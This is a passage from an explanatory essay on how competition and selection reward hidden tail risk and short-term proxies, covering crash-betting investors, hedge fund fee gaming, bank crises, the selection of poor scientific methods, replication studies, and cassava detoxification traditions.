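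Kuhle's claim that some irrational firms will always survive depends on there being infinitely many of them. If 1,000 firms each choose A nine times in ten, and A fails twice in twenty rounds, only one or two firms will remain. Blume and Easley made the same objection to the idea that lucky, overconfident investors could survive as a group. The mixed group can last only if its survivors expand or attract imitators between disasters. If they do, even 100 survivors out of 1,000 can rebuild it.

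With such rebuilding, a group grows fastest in the long run if it chooses each technology as often as that technology is safe, which here means choosing A nine times in ten. The accurate trader in a betting market follows the same rule on her own by splitting her money, but a single firm cannot follow it if it has to commit to one technology. Any firm that chooses B lowers its own chance of survival from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, so competent managers have no reason to choose it. The variety that would save the industry therefore has to come from mistakes, honest disagreement or someone willing to pay for it.

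## When does competition reward hidden risk of disaster?

A firm that prepares for a rare disaster may wait decades for it while less careful competitors grow faster. The problem is easiest to see in financial markets, where investors can bet directly on whether a disaster will happen.

Two investors start with equal wealth and trade claims on whether a market will crash, which has a true chance of 2 per cent a year. The realist believes the chance is 2 per cent, and the optimist believes it is 0.2 per cent. Both have logarithmic utility, meaning that doubling their wealth is worth as much to them when rich as when poor. Like the traders in the earlier betting market, they divide their money in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. In a quiet year, the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the realist's is multiplied by 0.998/0.98, a rise of about 1.8 per cent. In a crash, it is multiplied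 by 0.002/0.02, so it falls to a tenth. The ratio then takes about 127 quiet years to recover.

On average, the logarithm of his relative wealth falls by 0.028 a year. If the two are equally patient, he has the lower survival index and will eventually lose almost everything. But he gains on the realist in 98 years out of 100, and he is more likely than not to be ahead at any given point in the first 34 years. There is a 36 per cent chance of fifty years in a row without a disaster, which would leave him about 2.5 times as rich as she is.

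Insurance also gets cheaper during a long calm, even though the danger stays the same. At the start, a claim that pays a dollar in a crash costs 1.1 cents. After fifty quiet years, the optimist holds 71 per cent of the wealth and the claim costs about 0.7 cents. Those quiet years are only weak evidence for the optimist's view. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculates that estimating a 5 per cent yearly risk with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data. By the same formula, estimating a 2 per cent risk with a standard error of half a point takes 784 years.

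### An invented fund with an excellent record

Lo also showed how good a bet against disaster can look before the disaster happens. He invented a hypothetical hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for large investors, called Capital Decimation Partners. Every month it sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A put option works like insurance, in that the seller collects a premium and has to pay the buyer if the index falls below a set level. Here that level was about 7 per cent below the index's value when the option was sold. Lo applied this rule to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

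The rule requires no ability to pick shares or forecast prices, yet the fund would have returned 2,721 per cent over the eight years, compared with 367 per cent for the index. It would have lost money in 6 of the 96 months, while the index fell in 36. Its Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return relative to risk, would have been 1.94, about twice the index's 0.98.

In August and September 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and markets fell around the world, the fund would have lost 18 and then 16 per cent. It would then have gained 27 and 23 per cent in the next two months and finished the year up 87 per cent. A client might well have concluded that the manager could handle a crisis. But according to the economics blog Econbrowser, if the fund runs long enough, a market fall will eventually wipe out all its capital.

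A client who can see everything a fund owns may still miss the risk. Lo's second invented fund reproduces the gains and losses of someone who has sold a put option, without ever selling one. It does this by adjusting how much of a share it owns, buying as the price falls and selling as it rises, so its weekly positions look like those of a bargain hunter. Agarwal and Naik found in 2004 that the returns of many real hedge funds that invest in shares resemble those from selling put options, although this doesn't prove that their managers intended it.

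### Why performance fees attract imitators

A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that a manager with no skill can use tail risk to imitate any record a skilled manager could produce.

Say the manager has $100 million and wants to report a return 10 per cent above the market's. He sells options that oblige him to hand over the whole fund if some event with a 1-in-11 chance happens. At a fair price the options bring in $10 million, which he invests with the rest. If the event doesn't happen, he has beaten the market by 10 per cent. If it does, his clients lose everything. In general, if x₁, x₂, …, x_T are the factors by which he wants to beat the market in each of T years, his chance of success is at least

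1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

A fund manager who takes a hidden risk of disaster can beat the market by 10 per cent a year for ten years with a probability of 1/1.1¹⁰, or 39 per cent. If his yearly risk of disaster is 2 per cent, as in the crash example, he can beat the market by about 2 per cent a year. He then has a 36 per cent chance of doing so for fifty years. He may even believe that he has found a bargain, but the result for his clients is the same.

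Hedge funds commonly charge 2 per cent of assets each year plus 20 per cent of profits above a benchmark. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), an earlier version of the work, applies this fee to a fund that starts with $100 million when safe bonds pay 5 per cent. A manager who truly beats the bonds by 10 per cent a year earns more than $80 million in fees over ten years. An imitator who adds nothing earns more than $40 million on average.

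They then test the usual remedies. Many contracts have a high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. This doesn't affect an imitator who keeps the fund in bonds, because its value rises every year until it collapses. Deferring the bonus for ten years means he collects it only if the fund survives, but the bonus grows in the meantime. In their example, he has a 39 per cent chance of receiving $43 million, which is worth about $17 million on average before any management fees. (The paper gives $43 million as the average, but that is the payment if the fund survives.) Making him invest his own money doesn't help much either, because his bets are fair and his stake earns as much on average as it would have in bonds.

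Penalties deter skilled managers as much as imitators. Suppose a manager must deposit $20 million, which she forfeits if the fund collapses, and the target is to beat the benchmark by 25 per cent over the life of the contract. A skilled manager could have earned an extra $5 million by investing the deposit herself, so she signs only if the fee exceeds $5 million. An imitator has an 80 per cent chance of collecting the fee and a 20 per cent chance of losing the deposit, which costs him $4 million on average. He signs if 80 per cent of the fee exceeds $4 million, which also means a fee above $5 million, so any fee that attracts the skilled manager attracts the imitator too.

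This argument assumes that managers care only about their average earnings. A manager who fears ruin would need a larger fee, though he could reduce the danger by running several funds under different names, each with a separate bet. The proof also assumes that clients see only returns. Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers have to reveal their strategies and risks for clients to recognise them.

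Waiting for a longer record is hardly practical. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, consider a client who thinks a manager is equally likely to be skilled or imitating skill. If the manager's returns are 8 per cent above the market every year, she needs 38 years of them to be 95 per cent sure of skill. That is almost as long as the 44 years given earlier for an ordinary fund manager with noisy returns, even though these returns are perfectly steady.

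Noe and Young also show that rewarding the prevention of disasters is expensive. For example, a bank worth £1 billion might have a 1 per cent chance of collapse, which a diligent risk manager would prevent. Diligence takes effort he values at £10,000, and nobody can check whether he makes that effort. If he earns £p only if the bank survives, he gets an average of £0.99p by neglecting his work and £(p − 10,000) by being diligent. The bank must therefore pay him at least £1 million to make diligence worthwhile, and it must pay every time because a diligent manager's bank always survives.

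A scientist with the same cost of effort and a 1 per cent chance of a valuable invention also needs a £1 million prize. But the company pays only if she succeeds, so the prize costs it £10,000 on average. If the risk manager has a typical dislike of risk, his pay falls to about £330,000, which is still 33 times the cost of his effort.

### Judged against rivals

In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), Raghuram Rajan, then research director of the International Monetary Fund, argued that changes in finance had made such risks more attractive. He contrasted modern investment managers with the bankers of the 1950s and 1960s, who earned largely fixed salaries and worked for banks whose competition was limited by regulation. These bankers gained little from a good year, while a bad one could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. They were therefore very cautious,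 although Rajan adds that the system as a whole was very inefficient.

Investment managers gain more from good results than they lose from bad ones, and their pay and ability to attract new clients depend on how they compare with other managers. In the crash example, the realist's fund has fallen about 9 per cent behind the optimist's after five quiet years. Her clients can see the gap but not the risk that explains it. Rajan thought tail risks were the easiest kind to conceal, because they don't appear in most periodic reports.

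Managers who are judged against their rivals also have a reason to make the same investments, since a manager who loses money when everyone else does has not underperformed. A crash then removes fewer reckless managers, because if every fund has sold the same insurance, they all do equally badly and clients have no reason to prefer one to another. Rajan thought that taking hidden risks and copying rivals would reinforce each other in a boom, and he warned of a greater, though still small, chance of a "catastrophic meltdown". His warning was impressive, since the financial crisis began two years later, but it doesn't show how much of the crisis was caused by managers' pay.

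Later evidence on pay is milder. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers* (Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino, 2025) studied mutual funds that charge a fee for beating a benchmark. Stronger short-term incentives led managers to depart further from the benchmark, and the prospect of future fees weakened this effect. But a manager can depart from a benchmark without taking a hidden risk of ruin, and mutual funds have less freedom than hedge funds to take one.

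### Learning from whoever is left

People who want to know what makes an organisation succeed usually study organisations that still exist. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell argued that this leads them to false beliefs about good management, particularly a mistaken admiration for risk.

Suppose a hundred separate countries each have a market like the one in the crash example, with one realist and one optimist. After fifty years, about 36 countries have had no crash, and their optimists are 2.5 times as rich as their realists. In the other 64, at least one crash has left the optimist no more than a quarter as rich as the realist. If the funds in those 64 countries close and disappear from the records, a researcher will find 36 optimists, all richer than their local realists. Even a careful comparison could lead her to conclude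 that optimism makes investors richer.

Lo found the same difficulty with hedge fund databases, few of which keep the histories of funds that have closed.

Including the failures would help, but people also describe the same behaviour differently depending on how it turned out. Denrell told Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2004) that observers call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when the behaviour was essentially the same. In 2010 he and Christina Fang found that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, because people who make many extreme predictions are the most likely to get one right. They used a model, experiments and economists' forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey.

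Imitation can therefore spread a hidden risk much faster than differences in growth can. If 5 per cent of the remaining realists copy the optimists each year, only 8 per cent of the original realists are left after fifty years without a disaster. Copying successful rivals usually helps selection because it passes traits on, as heredity does, but here it passes on the trait that will ruin the imitators.

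### The same banks in two crises

Banks offer a way to test these arguments because many have been through more than one crisis. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012) asked whether a bank's losses in 1998 predicted its losses in the crisis that began in 2007. A bank that suffered in 1998 might have learned to be careful, or it might have kept the business model that caused its losses. The two crises might also have been too different for losses in the first to predict losses in the second.

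The evidence favours the view that banks kept the same business model. *Bank Performance in 1998 Explains Performance during the Recent Crisis*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that for each percentage point of share value that a bank lost in 1998, it lost another 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. The study covered some 347 banks. A bank whose shares fell by 30 per cent in 1998 would thus be expected to lose 6.6 points a year more in the later period than one whose shares fell by 20 per cent. Losses in 1998 also predicted which banks would fail, according to Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012).

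Having the same chief executive in both crises did not explain the result, so the vulnerability seems to belong to the bank rather than to one person. Selection requires this kind of persistence. But the banks that did badly in both crises also tended to have grown faster, borrowed more relative to their own capital and relied more on short-term funding. If growth and vulnerability go together, vulnerable banks will make up a growing share of the industry between crises. A bank also had to survive 1998 to appear in the comparison, so the first crisis left many vulnerable banks in business.

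High profits are also a warning sign. Meiselman, Nagel and Purnanandam (2023), in *Judging Banks' Risk by the Profits They Report*, reason that risky loans must pay more in good times to make up for losses in bad ones, so unusual profits may indicate hidden risk. They found that banks with a high return on equity (profit divided by the owners' capital) were more exposed to severe losses in the 2007–2010 crisis and in the one that followed Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023. A 2018 version of the paper also covers the American savings and loan crisis. The measure is imperfect because profits may arrive some time after a bank takes the risk, as Chicago Booth's *Four Ways to Avoid the Next Silicon Valley Bank* notes, and because some profitable banks are just well run. But shareholders reward managers partly for return on equity, so they will often be rewarding exposure to the next crisis.

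Other research suggests that trouble can make banks cautious. *Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?* (Bouwman and Malmendier, 2015) uses American data from 1984 to 2010. Banks that had survived a period with too little capital later held more capital, and had fewer bad loans and steadier earnings 10 to 25 years afterwards. These banks may have learned from the experience, or the pattern may be due to selection because banks that remained reckless failed and dropped out of the data.

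These findings can be reconciled with the evidence from 1998, because banks may learn caution only from a near-miss that threatens their existence. A fall in the share price is much less frightening than running short of capital, and many banks recovered from 1998 without coming close to failure.

People can also carry the lesson from one bank to another. *CEOs' Prior Professional Experiences and Bank Risk* follows the careers of 658 chief executives of American banks from 1992 to 2022. Those who had worked at a distressed bank before becoming chief executive led banks with more capital and more liquid assets, such as cash. Recent bad experiences had a stronger effect than older ones, and good experiences had none. Boards that already wanted caution might have chosen such people, so the experience may not be the whole cause. If it is, the lesson weakens as the crisis recedes, and a bank can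 lose it when its chief executive retires.

### How long must a judge wait?

If the yearly chance of a crash is p, and one crash outweighs everything gained in the quiet years, the realist is more likely than not to be ahead after about 0.69/p years. That is about 35 years if p is 2 per cent and 7 years if it is 10 per cent. At 2 per cent, a bank that compares the realist and the optimist after five years will prefer the optimist nine times in ten. If the optimist then leaves with his bonus, his successor faces any later crash. His chance of never seeing a crash in a thirty-year career is 55 per cent.

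Banks typically defer bonuses for only three to five years. Noe and Young describe a trader who takes a 5 per cent yearly risk of ruin, beats the market by 5 per cent otherwise, and earns a fifth of the excess. If his bank pays him every year, he collects 1 per cent of the fund each year until ruin. If it pays him once after five years, he has a 77 per cent chance of collecting about 5.5 per cent. Either way, he earns about 4.3 per cent on average over the five years, ignoring changes in the size of the fund, so deferral gives him almost no reason to take less risk.

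Capital rules instead limit how much a bank can bet. Suppose a rule in the crash example forbids any position that would lose the optimist more than half his relative wealth in a crash. He then has to bet as if the chance of a crash were 1 per cent, and his yearly gain on the realist falls from 1.8 to 1.0 per cent. After fifty years without a crash, he is 1.7 times as rich as she is, rather than 2.5 times. Competition still favours him in such years, but by less, and a crash does less damage.

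Such a rule depends on measuring risk correctly, and banks have reason to choose assets that look safer than they are. Meiselman and colleagues found that return on equity predicted exposure much better than the usual measures, which weight each asset by its supposed risk. A regulator could therefore treat unusually high profits as a reason to look closer. Lo draws a comparison with reinsurers, who insure other insurers against catastrophes. Reinsurers also sell protection against rare disasters, but they estimate the possible losses in advance and set aside capital to cover them.

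Directors' legal duties also seem to matter. Some American states passed laws that let directors consider long-term interests and the interests of people other than shareholders. *Does Bank Stakeholder Orientation Enhance Financial Stability?* (2019) compared banks using the different dates when states passed these laws, and found that the affected banks raised their capital and lent to safer borrowers. On average, they became safer without a significant change in performance.

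Rajan preferred to put managers' own wealth at risk. Foster and Young proved that this fails with managers who care only about average earnings, but few people care so little about ruin. An investor with logarithmic utility would refuse any bet that she knew had even a small chance of taking everything she owned. Liability therefore restrains people who understand the risk they are taking. It would not change the behavior of the optimist in the crash example, who already bears all his own losses and bets because he thinks a crash is a tenth as likely as it is. A limit on the size of his bet would restrain him whatever he believed.

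## What happens when selection acts on short-term measures?

An investor who judges a fund by five years of returns is using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the fund manager's skill. Universities use publications as a proxy, shareholders use quarterly profits, and AI developers use benchmark scores. When jobs and money depend on a proxy, practices that raise it spread, even if they harm the quality it stands for.

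The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in 1976 that heavy reliance on any social indicator tends to corrupt both the indicator and the activity it monitors. This is usually explained by people deliberately chasing the number, but selection can produce the same result without that intention. A scientist may sincerely believe in a poor method, get a good job because the method yields many papers, and teach it to her students.

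### A hundred honest laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled this process with 100 laboratories that never cheat. The labs test new hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and publish only positive results. Each lab has a power, W, which is its chance of detecting a true effect. It also has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which represents the care it takes to avoid false positives (reports of effects that don't exist). Its false-positive rate is

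α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Care takes time, so a lab's chance of starting a study in any round is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

All the labs begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and a 62.5 per cent chance of starting a study. Lowering the effort to 15 raises the false-positive rate to 20 per cent and the chance of starting a study to 76.5 per cent.

A study gives a positive result with probability 0.1W + 0.9α. The careful lab publishes about 0.08 papers a round and the hasty lab about 0.20, two and a half times as many. About 36 per cent of the careful lab's published findings are false, compared with 69 per cent of the hasty lab's. The hasty lab also finds slightly more true effects, because it has the same power and runs more studies, but readers can't tell which of its findings are true.

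After each round, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one that has earned the most from its publications. The new lab inherits its parent's traits, with occasional small random changes, as a student takes her supervisor's methods to her own lab. The simulations ran for a million rounds, or about 10,000 lab lifetimes, so they show the direction of change better than its speed.

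When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power evolve, power rose until the labs reported every hypothesis as true. They thought no real lab could get away with this, so they fixed power and let effort evolve instead. Effort fell and false findings multiplied. At the minimum effort of 1, the formulas give a false-positive rate of 67 per cent, and 88 per cent of published findings are false.

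### What replication can repair

Replication, in which a lab repeats an earlier study and may expose careless work, did not stop effort from collapsing in Smaldino and McElreath's model, even under favourable conditions. Journals published every replication, and each brought a lab half as much credit as a new finding. If a replication failed, the original lab lost 100 times the credit it had gained from the finding. The share of studies that were replications slowly rose from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. When the researchers instead fixed the share at 50 per cent, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

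A failed replication is like the rare crash that ruins a reckless fund. With enough replication, careful labs earn more on average than hasty ones. But some hasty labs avoid a failed replication by luck, and the most successful of these earn more than any careful lab. The program copies the best of ten labs, so it keeps copying the lucky, hasty ones. Replication would work better if average performance decided which methods spread, or if other labs checked every finding several times.

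Smaldino and McElreath expect the decline whenever negative results are harder to publish or scientists can produce more by putting in less effort. They add that scientists' careers also depend on how important their topics are and how much their peers respect them, and that these may be enough to maintain quality in some fields.

### Five small studies or one large one

The same researchers looked for signs of this process in studies' statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that psychology studies had too little power, and many others repeated the warning. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers published from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and showed no sign of rising over the five decades.

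Low statistical power might persist because a lab can get more positive results to publish from several small studies than from one large one, whether or not the effect they test is real. In a simple comparison of two groups, detecting a small effect with a power of 0.24 takes roughly 80 people per group, while a power of 0.8 takes roughly 390. With about 790 participants, a lab can therefore run one large study or five small ones. If the effect is real, the large study produces an average of 0.8 positive results, and the small ones produce 1.2 in total. If it isn't real, the averages are 0.05 and 0.25.

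Competition for jobs also grew. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research organisation CNRS had 12.5 publications on average in 2005 and 22 in 2013. But low statistical power would also persist if scientists deliberately ran small studies to publish more, or couldn't afford large ones. The survey is therefore consistent with the selection argument but doesn't prove it, as Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge.

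### When careful work pays

In the 2016 model, effort only reduces the number of papers. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, gave it a benefit as well. Their labs can put effort into theory and reading before choosing a hypothesis, so a careful lab tests more hypotheses that are true. The chance that a lab's hypothesis is true is

P(T) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

where b₀ is the chance with minimum effort and b₁ is the most that effort can achieve.

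If every hypothesis had a 1 per cent chance of being true, effort collapsed. It also collapsed if every hypothesis had a 25 per cent chance, because careless labs benefited as much as careful ones. But if labs had to work to raise the chance from 1 per cent towards 25, effort rose, and false positives stayed close to the lowest rate the field's methods allowed.

This outcome can depend on labs changing their methods only in small steps. Suppose that labs always detect true effects, that great care can reduce the false-positive rate to 4 per cent, and that effort takes as much time as in the 2016 model. By Stewart and Plotkin's formulas, a lab with an effort of 7 publishes 0.21 papers a round. If it cuts its effort to 2, it publishes 0.19, because it tests more false hypotheses and still rejects most of them. But if it cuts its effort to 1, it declares every hypothesis true and publishes a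 paper every round. Like Alchian's near-sighted grasshopper, labs that move in small steps never reach that higher output, so good practice survives. Stewart and Plotkin found that bad science is always a stable outcome too.

Replication helps more in their model than in the earlier one. A fixed rate of replication can preserve careful work in fields where theory or methods are too weak to preserve it on their own. But when labs could choose how much to replicate and failures carried a heavy penalty, replication nearly disappeared.

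Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, asked whether funders and journals could help while universities kept counting papers. In their model, labs need grants to run studies, reviewers catch some errors, and journals may publish negative results. Careful labs work as fast as careless ones, so carelessness gives a lab an advantage only by producing more positive results.

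Publishing negative results helped only if they counted almost as much as positive ones. If journals publish 90 per cent of negative results, a lab that reports every false hypothesis as true still publishes 9 per cent more papers than one with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, when both have a power of 0.8. Because the program copies the most productive of ten labs, even this small advantage eventually makes the high false-positive rate spread.

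Peer review had to be nearly perfect to improve the labs' methods. When journals published no negative results and reviewers caught nine errors in ten, the careless lab still published twice as many papers as the careful one. Review cut false findings from 92 to 53 per cent of the careless lab's papers, but it didn't stop careless methods from spreading.

Some reformers want funders to award grants by lottery. In the model, a pure lottery slowed the decline but ended no better than giving grants to the labs with the most publications. A lottery treats all labs alike, so it could not counteract the universities' preference for productive labs. Giving grants to the labs with the lowest false-positive rates worked well, particularly when grants were small and labs needed many of them. Smaldino and colleagues suggest that awarding a fifth of grants this way may be enough. A lottery that excluded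 only labs with false-positive rates above 30 per cent often reduced false findings by 60 per cent compared with a pure lottery.

These models predict different outcomes for good practice because they differ on whether careful work helps a lab compete. In the 2016 model, careful work only reduces the number of papers a lab publishes. In Stewart and Plotkin's model it can increase that number, and in the lottery model it can help a lab win grants. The lottery result also requires the funder to know each lab's false-positive rate. Real funders have to infer that rate from signs such as sample sizes and published data, which scientists can learn to imitate.

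### How reliable are published findings?

The largest recent test comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The samples were large enough to give the typical replication more than a 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original.

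The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies, which explains about 6 per cent of the variation in an outcome, to 0.10 in the replications, which explains 1 per cent. Some decline was likely because the researchers chose only positive results to replicate, and these are more often lucky overestimates. The success rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent across thirteen definitions of success. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, since the new study may differ in some way that matters. Still, the results are much better than the end state of the 2016 model, in which only about one finding in eight is true.

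In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported valid replications of 45 laboratory experiments. Between 20 and 44 per cent succeeded, depending on the criterion. Replications tended to be weaker when the original article's last author, who in biomedicine is usually the head of the lab, published more often. Selection for output could spread poor methods only if this relationship held. But a correlation across 45 experiments is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that students copied poor methods.

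SCORE also checked whether other researchers could reproduce published results using the same data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24 per cent of 600 papers. Researchers reproduced the results, at least approximately, for 74 per cent of the 143 papers they could test, and for 91 per cent of those whose authors had shared both data and code.

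All these papers are from 2018 or earlier, before many journals tightened their rules. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, tested 110 articles from 2022 and 2023 in leading journals that require authors to share data and code. They reproduced 85 per cent of the results. When they made other reasonable choices in the analysis, 72 per cent of the significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction. In these journals, the share of papers with data and code attached rose from 59 per cent in 2014 to about 90 per cent in 2021–2023. Where a journal appointed a data editor to enforce the rules, much of the improvement came within a year.

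Reproducing a calculation is an easier test than repeating a study with new data, so the 85 per cent doesn't mean that these findings are more likely to be true than SCORE's. Brodeur and colleagues also found an unusually large number of published results just past the threshold for statistical significance, a sign that journals or authors still favour positive findings.

Psychologists have changed how they work too. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) examined about 240,000 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024. Results that only just reach statistical significance replicate less often, and their share of significant results fell in every branch of psychology. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, the median sample in social psychology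 rose from 80–100 people to about 250. If researchers split such samples into two equal groups, the power to detect a small effect would rise from about 0.16 to 0.35, so the larger studies would still miss a small effect about two times in three.

Labs with better methods could hardly have replaced the others in little more than a decade, because scientific careers last longer than that. Established scientists probably changed their own methods after public failures and new journal rules. The 2016 model leaves out this kind of change because its labs keep their traits for life. The rewards have also partly changed. Top journals used to publish weaker results than other journals, and now they publish stronger ones. But researchers at the highest-ranked universities still tend to report the weakest results. Bogdan attributes about two thirds of that pattern to their choice of expensive and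 subtle topics, so the pattern is only limited evidence that universities reward poor methods.

### Prevention earns no credit

Organisations face a similar problem when the benefits of good work arrive after the people who did it have moved on. Suppose a factory's staff spend 32 hours a week on production and 8 on maintenance and improvement. If the manager moves those 8 hours to production, output immediately rises by 25 per cent. Without maintenance, productivity then falls by 2 per cent a month. Monthly output stays above its old level for about eleven months, and total output since the change stays ahead for almost two years.

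A manager promoted after two years therefore leaves with about as good a record as if she had maintained the plant, but the plant's productivity has fallen by 38 per cent. To start repairing it, her successor would have to move hours out of production, which would immediately reduce output by another fifth, so he may prefer to push the staff harder.

Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who wrote the 2001 article *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, call this a capability trap. Their 2002 study compared two improvement programmes at the same company. The manufacturing programme cut the time needed to make a product from more than fifteen days to about one. The other programme tried to reform product development and largely failed. Staff quickly saw the benefits of better manufacturing, but a better way of developing products could take years to show results, and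 they had deadlines to meet in the meantime.

Repenning and Sterman also explain why managers don't learn from the trap. When output falls, a manager may decide that the workers are lazy and put pressure on them. The workers then skip maintenance, output rises, and the manager concludes that she was right. By the time the machines break down, the cause is hard to trace. A comparison of two programmes can't establish how common this is, but the explanation doesn't require anyone to be careless or dishonest.

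Stephen Terry measured a related effect in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023). Research spending reduces this year's profit, so a manager who is about to miss a profit target can cut research to reach it. Terry compared American listed companies that just met analysts' forecasts with those that just missed them. Companies that just met the forecasts had lower growth in research spending and less innovation afterwards, while managers who just missed were paid less. He estimated with an economic model that cutting research to meet profit targets lowers economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

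Terry estimates that quarterly targets would make the economy about 2.5 per cent smaller after fifty years. That is a large loss, but it doesn't suggest that targets have crippled corporate research. Targets may also discourage managers from wasting money on favourite projects, a benefit that Terry's model includes. His estimate covers only research, though, and companies can also meet targets by postponing maintenance or training.

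Voters can also give governments an incentive to favor short-term results. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared votes in American presidential elections with federal disaster spending by county. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after disasters, but not where it had spent more on preparing for them. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

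The government spent far less on preparedness than on relief, so any effect of preparedness spending on votes would have been harder to detect. The result still makes sense, because voters can see a relief cheque but not the damage that a stronger levee prevented. An official who prepares well will gain little electoral advantage over one who responds generously afterwards, even if preparing saves far more money.

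### When a proxy still selects for quality

A proxy can be imperfect and still improve a population. Let z be the quality that people want and M the score that decides who succeeds. Write

M = az + G

where a is how much each unit of quality adds to the score before the decision, and G is everything else that raises the score, including luck and shortcuts. By Price's equation, selection on the score raises average quality if

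Cov(M, z) = a Var(z) + Cov(G, z) > 0

and copying is good enough to preserve the gain. If shortcuts have nothing to do with quality, the second term is zero and any positive a will do. But shortcuts often take the place of good work, so members with higher quality tend to have a lower G and the second term is negative.

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, a is 1, and the correlation between quality and G is −0.8. If G has a standard deviation of 0.5, the covariance between quality and the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and selection favours quality. If the standard deviation of G grows to 2, the covariance is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and selection favours poor work. A proxy can therefore work well until people depend on it and find more ways to raise their scores without improving their work. Rules on sharing data and minimum standards for grants help by limiting such shortcuts.

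Delay lowers a, which falls to zero if quality doesn't affect the score until after the decision. If G has a standard deviation of 0.5, the covariance is then −0.4, so even modest shortcuts make selection work against quality. Long-horizon competence is especially vulnerable to this. People who want to select for it need an earlier sign, such as the share of a factory's machines that pass a surprise inspection. Such a sign will work as long as faking it is harder than maintaining the machines.

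## Can cultures acquire protection against harms that nobody sees?

A manager who cuts maintenance will see output fall within a year or so, even if she misreads the cause. Other harms take decades to appear and leave almost no clue to their cause. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how practices change as people learn from one another, argue that traditions can protect people from such harms even when nobody who follows the traditions knows why. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the best-known case for this view, and his main examples concern food.

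### A poison that takes years

Bitter cassava, a starchy tropical root, contains compounds that release cyanide. A large dose causes vomiting and diarrhoea. Small doses over many years can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs, even though the food tastes fine. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink and let the rest stand for two more days before baking it. Little cyanide remains, but the work takes women about a quarter of their day.

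University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints Henrich's account of why one person could hardly work out how to detoxify bitter cassava. He imagines a mother who thinks the processing is meant to remove the bitter taste. She finds a much shorter process that does this and gains time for her children. Her family falls ill only years or decades later. Because the full method works, girls who learn it rarely see anyone poisoned and can't tell what each step prevents. Henrich says peoples in the Americas who have eaten bitter cassava for thousands of years show no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning.

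The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks this gives the cooks too little credit. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* (Cognition and Culture), he points out that the early steps, through boiling, remove most of the cyanide and have obvious effects. Henrich agrees that boiling reduces the bitterness and prevents the immediate sickness. Trial and error could therefore explain much of the protection. The two-day wait is harder to explain that way, though a cook might keep it because she prefers the resulting bread.

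Tukanoans could also avoid most of the processing work by growing cassava with less cyanide. *Why "Bitter" Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) notes that they grow mainly bitter kinds although less toxic ones are available, perhaps because the bitter kinds yield more reliably. If so, processing lets them eat a more productive crop, and they can see that benefit at every harvest.

### Cassava in Africa

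Portuguese traders brought cassava to Africa in the sixteenth century without the Amazonian methods for processing it. African farmers developed their own, such as soaking the roots for several days. But konzo, a sudden and irreversible paralysis of the legs, still affects people who eat poorly processed cassava. *DNA methylation patterns associated with konzo in Sub-Saharan Africa* lists seven countries where it is endemic, all in Africa. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, count 6,788 cases in papers published up to 2009 and cite unofficial reports that suggest at least 100,000 by 2000.

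This could mean that four centuries are too short for a culture to acquire full protection. But konzo also requires a diet low in protein. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in three countries in which people of the same ethnic group, living only 5 km away, had fish or game to eat and almost no konzo. Outbreaks also tend to come during drought, famine or war, when people often fail to process cassava properly, according to the *World Health Organization estimates of the global and regional disease burden*. Many victims may therefore have known a safe method but been too hungry to wait.

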